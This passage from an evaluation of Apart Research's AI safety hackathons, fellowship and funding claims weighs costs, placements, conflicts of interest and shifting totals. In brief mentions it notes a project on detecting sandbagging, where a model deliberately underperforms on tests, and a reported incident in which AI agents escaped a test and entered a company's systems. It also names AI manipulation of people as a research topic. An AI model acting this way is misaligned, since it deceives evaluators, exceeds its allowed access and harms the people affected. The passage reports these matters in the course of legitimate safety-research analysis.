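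Dividing the credit is even harder. Dana and colleagues wrote that most people at the Apart events already knew about AI safety, many presumably from the unit's own courses and camps. They recommended the hackathons as a very cheap way for such students to begin research in two days, because the unit only had to book a room and Apart paid for the food. The unit's teams won three prizes, though none had yet finished and published a project. The two hackathons the unit designed itself cost about €12,000 and reached 150 students, three of whom became highly involved. These results seem to support Segerie's preference for Apart's format, but the comparison isn't fair, because EffiSciences used its own hackathons to introduce students to AI safety, while Apart's mostly drew people EffiSciences had already persuaded.

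By coincidence, Apart's totals give almost the same number. Its 26 placements over 42 Sprints come to 0.62 per Sprint. It would be tempting to treat one figure as confirming the other, but they measure different things:

| | Segerie's 0.6 | Apart's 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Full-time equivalents of safety work, including study | People who took a job or research post |
| Allowance for what would have happened anyway | Yes, by the organisers' own estimate | None |
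| Support included | The hackathon | The hackathon and, for some, the Studio and Fellowship |
| Size of the event | One local site | A whole Sprint, online and at every site |

The last row makes the largest difference. If each Sprint had had three sites as productive as Paris, 42 Sprints would have produced about 76 full-time equivalents, nearly three times Apart's number of placements. Paris was probably unusual, because EffiSciences also ran bootcamps, university courses and weekly meetings that keen participants could join after a hackathon. The organiser of the Bogotá site, a volunteer with a full-time job, wrote in *Running the Bogotá hub* that people wanted to continue after the weekend but nobody had time to help them. Apart acknowledged in November 2025 that it had collected only limited data on people at local sites, so it may also have missed some successes.

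No outside evaluator seems to have tried to settle such questions for Apart alone. AI Safety Camp, which brings newcomers together in teams for part-time research projects, commissioned an assessment of its own program from Arb, a research consultancy. Arb surveyed and traced former participants and in early 2024 estimated that 5 to 10% of them had become safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each. The camp paid for the work, and the estimate depends partly on what alumni believed they would have done otherwise, so it is not conclusive either, but it does give donors a cost per additional researcher. To match even the $30,000 figure, Apart's planned budget of $954,800 would have had to produce about 32 additional researchers a year. Apart had counted 26 placements since its founding, including any that would have happened without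 its help. Apart could reasonably object that its budget also pays for papers and that its count of placements is incomplete, and an assessment like Arb's could have adjusted for both.

### Kran's move to Seldon

Donors also had to consider who would run Apart. Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, supported the campaign and commented on Kran's change of role. Apart replied that Kran had become chairman of the board and was interim chief executive, mainly to find a strong replacement. Kran was also building Seldon, an accelerator for AI security start-ups, which Apart called a "for-profit sister organization". Apart would keep to public-good research and training mid-career people, while Seldon would help useful technology grow quickly.

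Chen had a professional connection to Apart through Manifund, which runs a venue called Mox. Manifund named Apart among the programmes it hoped to host there in a 2025 funding application for the venue. Mox also hosted Seldon's first two groups of start-ups, according to Manifund's newsletter, *The Fox Says*. These ties don't discredit Chen's support, and they may well mean that Chen knows both organisations better than a stranger would.

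The arrangement could benefit Apart, since new security companies need the kind of people it trains, but it also creates a conflict of interest. In its Manifund proposal, Seldon listed hiring help through the Apart network, including a hackathon for 1,000 people, among the benefits its start-ups had received. Apart's donors had helped build that network, and Kran now had a leading role in both organisations. In its reply to Chen, Apart explained how the organisations' purposes differed, but not who would pay for shared work or who would decide if their interests diverged.

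A donor who read only the campaign proposal would not have known that Apart Research was looking for a chief executive. In the proposal, Apart listed Kran as "Co-founder and advisor" and Finn Metz, Seldon's other co-founder, as an adviser on operations and funding, but did not mention Seldon. Kran's role may have changed during the campaign.

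## The November 2025 funding post and the 2026 figures

Jaime Raldúa, listed as a research engineer in Apart Research's campaign proposal, is now its chief executive and wrote its next public appeal under the forum name JaimeRV. In *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent*, JaimeRV (2025) wrote on the EA Forum on 23 November that Apart was working at capacity with about four full-time staff, half as many as the campaign budget had covered, and could not take on all its qualified applicants without more money.

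### A wide entry and a narrow exit

JaimeRV described Apart's programmes as a funnel with "a wide entry and a narrow exit". Anyone can try a Sprint without leaving a job or moving to another city, and Apart then keeps only those with the strongest work. Apart particularly wanted people with experience in engineering or in sciences such as physics, biology and economics.

This is a sensible way to find people. It is hard to tell from a CV whether an engineer who has never worked on AI would be good at safety research, and a weekend project gives Apart something to judge. But the argument is about selection more than training. If Apart mainly finds good people, its counterfactual effect depends on whether employers and other programmes would have missed them. JaimeRV gave no figures on that, such as how many fellows had applied elsewhere and been rejected.

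Other organisations can also use the funnel by commissioning a Sprint on a subject they care about and seeing who takes part. One of JaimeRV's examples is the creation of "hundreds of Tasks" for METR. Apart Research's *From Idea to Impact*, its home page around the time of the 2025 campaign, is more exact. It reports that a hackathon with METR drew over 100 people, who produced 230 ideas for evaluations and 28 practical implementations. "Hundreds" is right for the ideas, but the number of tasks METR could run on a model is presumably closer to 28.

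JaimeRV named six people whose careers Apart had helped. Cameron Tice founded Geodesic Research, which studies the safety of chain of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Zainab Ali Majid worked in digital forensics before founding Asymmetric Security. Sami Jawhar went to METR and Prithvi Shahani to Anthropic. Philip Quirke, an IT professional with no AI experience, became a research lead at Martian and took a job at FAR.AI, another safety organisation. Luke Marks became a research fellow at Anthropic.

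Quirke's and Majid's stories especially support the claim that Apart reaches people outside the field. The six stories are weaker evidence of what would have happened without Apart. Tice said that life changed at the moment of applying for a hackathon, which expresses gratitude more than it estimates Apart's effect. Only Marks gave a number, 1.5 to 2 years of "counterfactual career progress". This is one person's guess, though it is easier to believe than a claim that Marks would never have entered the field.

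Some of the labels are imprecise. JaimeRV listed Jawhar under "Placements at Frontier Labs", although METR evaluates frontier models and does not build them. JaimeRV linked to a longer spreadsheet of the "best case studies", so that list is a selection too.

### From survival to expansion

In June, Apart had told donors that its work would stop without their support. Its November post instead gave them a price list, and set no deadline or fundraising total.

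| | June 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One Sprint | About $16,700 | $12,500, for 300 or more people |
| One Sprint participant | $67 | About $42, from the price above |
| One Studio place | No price | $1,000 |
| One Fellowship place | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Participants would also get free computing from Apart's partners, worth over $1,000 per Studio place, over $5,000 per Fellowship place and $400 per Sprint team.

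In June, Apart would supposedly have closed without donations, so donors could claim a share of everything it went on to do. By November, it would continue with four staff even without new donations, so donors could claim only what their money added. However, JaimeRV did not say how long the existing money would last, so readers had to trust that Apart was no longer at risk of closing.

The November case has a weak point. Apart said it was at capacity, but also that one more participant would cost much less than the average. Both can be true of its Sprints, where it said it could take two to three times as many people for little extra money. They are hard to reconcile for the Fellowship, because somebody has to supervise each team. Once the supervisors have no time left, another fellow requires another supervisor:

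cost per extra fellow = cost of a new project manager ÷ number of extra fellows the manager can take on

JaimeRV estimated that a new research project manager would cost about $90,000 for 2026. If the manager worked only on the Fellowship, Apart would have to take 18 more fellows that year to keep its average cost per fellow at $5,000. JaimeRV did not say how many more it expected to take. Apart also wanted to hire a communications specialist for $80,000 and an engineer for $100,000. The three hires would have increased its staff from four to seven, almost the number it could not afford in June.

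Apart's earlier forecasts for the Fellowship are a reason for caution. In *Apart Research research and talent acceleration*, a Manifund appeal for money to grow in 2025, Apart planned for more than 2,000 Sprint participants and over 200 fellows. It may well have reached the Sprint target. But in June 2025 it counted 105 fellows since its founding, and in November the count was still 105.

The $12,500 Sprint price is hard to reconcile with other figures. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $130,050 for four Apart hackathons, or about $32,500 each, though the grants may have covered staff time that the $12,500 excludes. The organiser of a local hub in Bogotá spent about $3,430 on food, a rented house and other costs. Apart paid roughly $3,030 of that, nearly a quarter of the Sprint price. Other sites may have cost Apart much less, but $12,500 looks like the price of a mostly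 online event.

### Who used the research

JaimeRV also told donors that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office had used Apart's work. The Institute is a government body that tests advanced models, and the Office monitors whether AI companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

For Anthropic and the Institute, the evidence is one line about a project on detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. JaimeRV did not describe what either of them did with the method, which could have been a single trial or part of their regular testing. Donors reading the post have only Apart's own statement as evidence.

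Further down the post, the claim about the AI Office is more modest. JaimeRV wrote that DarkBench had led to an invitation for Kran to give the Office technical assistance on manipulation tests. JaimeRV also said that a critique of Meta's cybersecurity tests had helped Apart staff get invited to speak on a panel at the Office's first evaluations workshop. The invitations are a sign of respect, but they don't show that the Office used the research.

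The Office wanted outside help testing for manipulation. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a call for tenders, included harmful manipulation as one of six lots. Contractors would build private tests for the Commission and add existing public ones to its framework for assessing risk. DarkBench is one such public test. JaimeRV reported that Apart had applied for an EU tender to support a team of alumni and was waiting for the result. The application may have been for this tender.

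### The totals from 2025 to 2026

The June 2025 column below combines figures from the campaign proposal and from Apart's home page at about the same time. The early 2026 figures come from Apart's description of itself on Meetup, an events site, and the October 2026 figures come from Apart's *About* page.

| | June 2025 | November 2025 | Early 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint participants | 3,500+ | 5,000+ | 6,000+ | 8,700+ |
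| Sprints | 42 | 45 | 55 "events" | 50+ |
| Reports or projects | 485 | 485 | Not given | 1,700+ |
| Papers | 22 peer-reviewed | 22 peer-reviewed | 22 peer-reviewed | 60+ "publications in AI safety" |
| Fellows | 105 | 105 | Not given | 100+ |
| People in the Studio | 40 | 45 | Not given | Not given |
| Placements | 26 | 30 | Not given | Not given |

JaimeRV reported five hackathons since June, which would bring the total from 42 to 47, not 45. The fifth was taking place on the weekend of the post, so Apart may have left it out, but that would still give 46. Apart probably did include that weekend's participants, because the participant total rose by about 1,500 and this Sprint, run with the training organisation BlueDot Impact, had over 1,000. Apart may have counted one or two Sprints from around June in both figures. The 55 "events" of early 2026 may include workshops and meetups, but the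 number is consistent with "50+" either way.

Apart Research's home page already listed 485 reports alongside 42 Sprints, so in November the organization had updated the number of participants but not the number of reports.

The number of papers is harder to explain. The figure of 22 was also out of date by November, since JaimeRV listed six newly accepted papers and five more under review in the same post. If all of them were accepted, Apart would have had 33. To pass 60 by October 2026, it would have needed almost 30 more, though it had planned in 2025 for 10 to 15 a year. Apart more likely began counting other kinds of work, perhaps preprints, technical reports or papers by alumni. The new label does not prove this, because Apart's old home page also called the 22 "publications in AI safety". But Apart no longer uses the term "peer-reviewed", and a donor cannot tell how many of the 60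 meet that standard.

Apart's count of nationalities grew even faster, from 26 to over 120. People give their location, not their nationality, on the sign-up form for Apart's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), so the later figure may be the number of countries they signed up from.

### Sign-ups, people and projects

Two accounts of Sprints in 2026 help show what Apart means by a participant. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) described judging the AI Incident Response Sprint, which Apart and CeSIA held in September. The Sprint was about a July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other account is by the organiser of the Bogotá hub, one of 17 local sites of a different Sprint.

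| | September Sprint | Bogotá hub |
|---|---|---|
| Signed up or applied | 971 | 179 |
| Came on the first day | Not given | 33 |
| People who submitted a report | Not given | 25 |
| Projects submitted | 234 | 11 |

The Bogotá organiser could truthfully have reported 179, 33, 25 or 11. The drop from 179 to 33 was not all no-shows, because the rented house had limited room. Of the 33 people who came, 25 submitted something, which is impressive for a weekend that ended on a national election day.

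Apart seems to count sign-ups as participants, judging by both its early 2024 totals and its newer figures. Between June 2025 and October 2026, it added about 5,200 participants and 1,215 projects, or 4.3 participants per project, which is close to the September Sprint's 4.1 sign-ups per project. In Bogotá, there were only 2.3 people per project among those who submitted reports. If the September teams were the same size, about 530 people finished the Sprint, a little over half of those who signed up.

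This also affects the price of a Sprint. If the 300 people in the November price list are sign-ups, $12,500 would pay for about 72 projects by perhaps 165 people. That is about $76 for each person who finishes, which is still cheap. However, Apart Research described its 3,000 Sprint participants in one place on its old home page as "AI safety experimentalists", which would overstate the involvement of anyone who only filled in a form.

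Apart could publish a better number without collecting new data by counting the people who submit projects and removing repeats. The page for its *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), planned for 11 to 13 December, has one form for signing up and another for submitting a project, and the second asks for each team member's name and email address. Apart will need this count because it has given people more reasons to sign up. Every participant in the December Sprint gets $500 in credits from a sponsor, and anyone who refers a winner gets the same amount as the winner's prize.

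The projects vary a lot in quality. Judges score each one from 1 to 5 for impact, execution and presentation, and Apart defines a 3 as "solid hackathon work". Schipper judged eight reports and at first gave only three of them a 3 or more for execution. Schipper later thought that two of the eight were sound, and called this normal for a weekend. Eight reports are a small sample, but clearly not all of the 1,700 projects are useful research.

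Schipper also noticed that the scores had drifted, with the average for presentation rising from 2.50 in the first four reports to 3.25 in the last four. On rereading the first four, Schipper found that two deserved higher scores. The funnel depends on judgements like these, which Apart expects to take 20 to 30 minutes per report, so whether a team near the cut-off gets through may depend on when its report was read.

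The results from Bogotá are more encouraging about what newcomers can do. Of the 13 people there who answered a survey before the event, nine had at most taken a course or read about AI safety, and two had published in the field. Yet six of the hub's 11 projects scored in the top fifth of the 216 submitted across all sites. The organiser believed Bogotá was the only hub with expert mentors available all weekend, which may partly explain the high scores.

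### Apart's work in late 2026

Apart now presents itself as a research organisation first. It says it studies harmful manipulation by advanced AI, which Google DeepMind (2026) defines as exploiting people's emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices, as opposed to persuading them with facts. Apart builds benchmarks for this and tests models with them. Of the eight staff on its page, four are research scientists or evaluation engineers, including Akash Kundu, one of the DarkBench researchers. Two run the programmes, with Kamil Alaa coordinating the Sprints and Eitán Sprejer, who had praised Apart on Manifund during the campaign, leading the Fellowship.

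The new focus follows naturally from DarkBench, but that benchmark covers only part of the problem. It records what a chatbot writes, while the harm depends on whether people are influenced by it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studied the people, using 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India who interacted with a model on public policy, finance or health. A study of that size would be expensive for an organisation with eight staff.

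The three most recent Sprints are on incident response, groups of AI agents that act together, and ways to tell whether a person is steering an agent. These topics differ from those of Apart's own researchers, so people who enter through a Sprint may end up doing work far from theirs. On the pages for the last two of these Sprints, Apart offers selected teams a direct route to the Fellowship and does not mention the Studio.

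The Fellowship may be changing as well. Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua Veuthey* (2026) describes it as six to eight weeks of full-time, in-person work, whereas JaimeRV had said it lasted four to six months. The shorter programme could be a special version for Foresight's sites in San Francisco and Berlin. If Apart has changed the whole programme, the $5,000 price is out of date, and fellows in 2026 are not comparable with those in 2024.

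Apart's board has four members: Kran, Finn Metz, Buck Shlegeris and Mathias Kirk Bonde. Kran and Metz also founded Seldon, so the conflict of interest affects half the board. The other two could decide without them, but Apart does not say on its page whether it requires this.

Apart seems to have published no new impact report or funding post in late 2026. Its public page still lists the number of publications, fellows, projects, participants, Sprints and nationalities. It no longer lists the number of placements, so the latest figure for people who found work in the field is 30, from November 2025.
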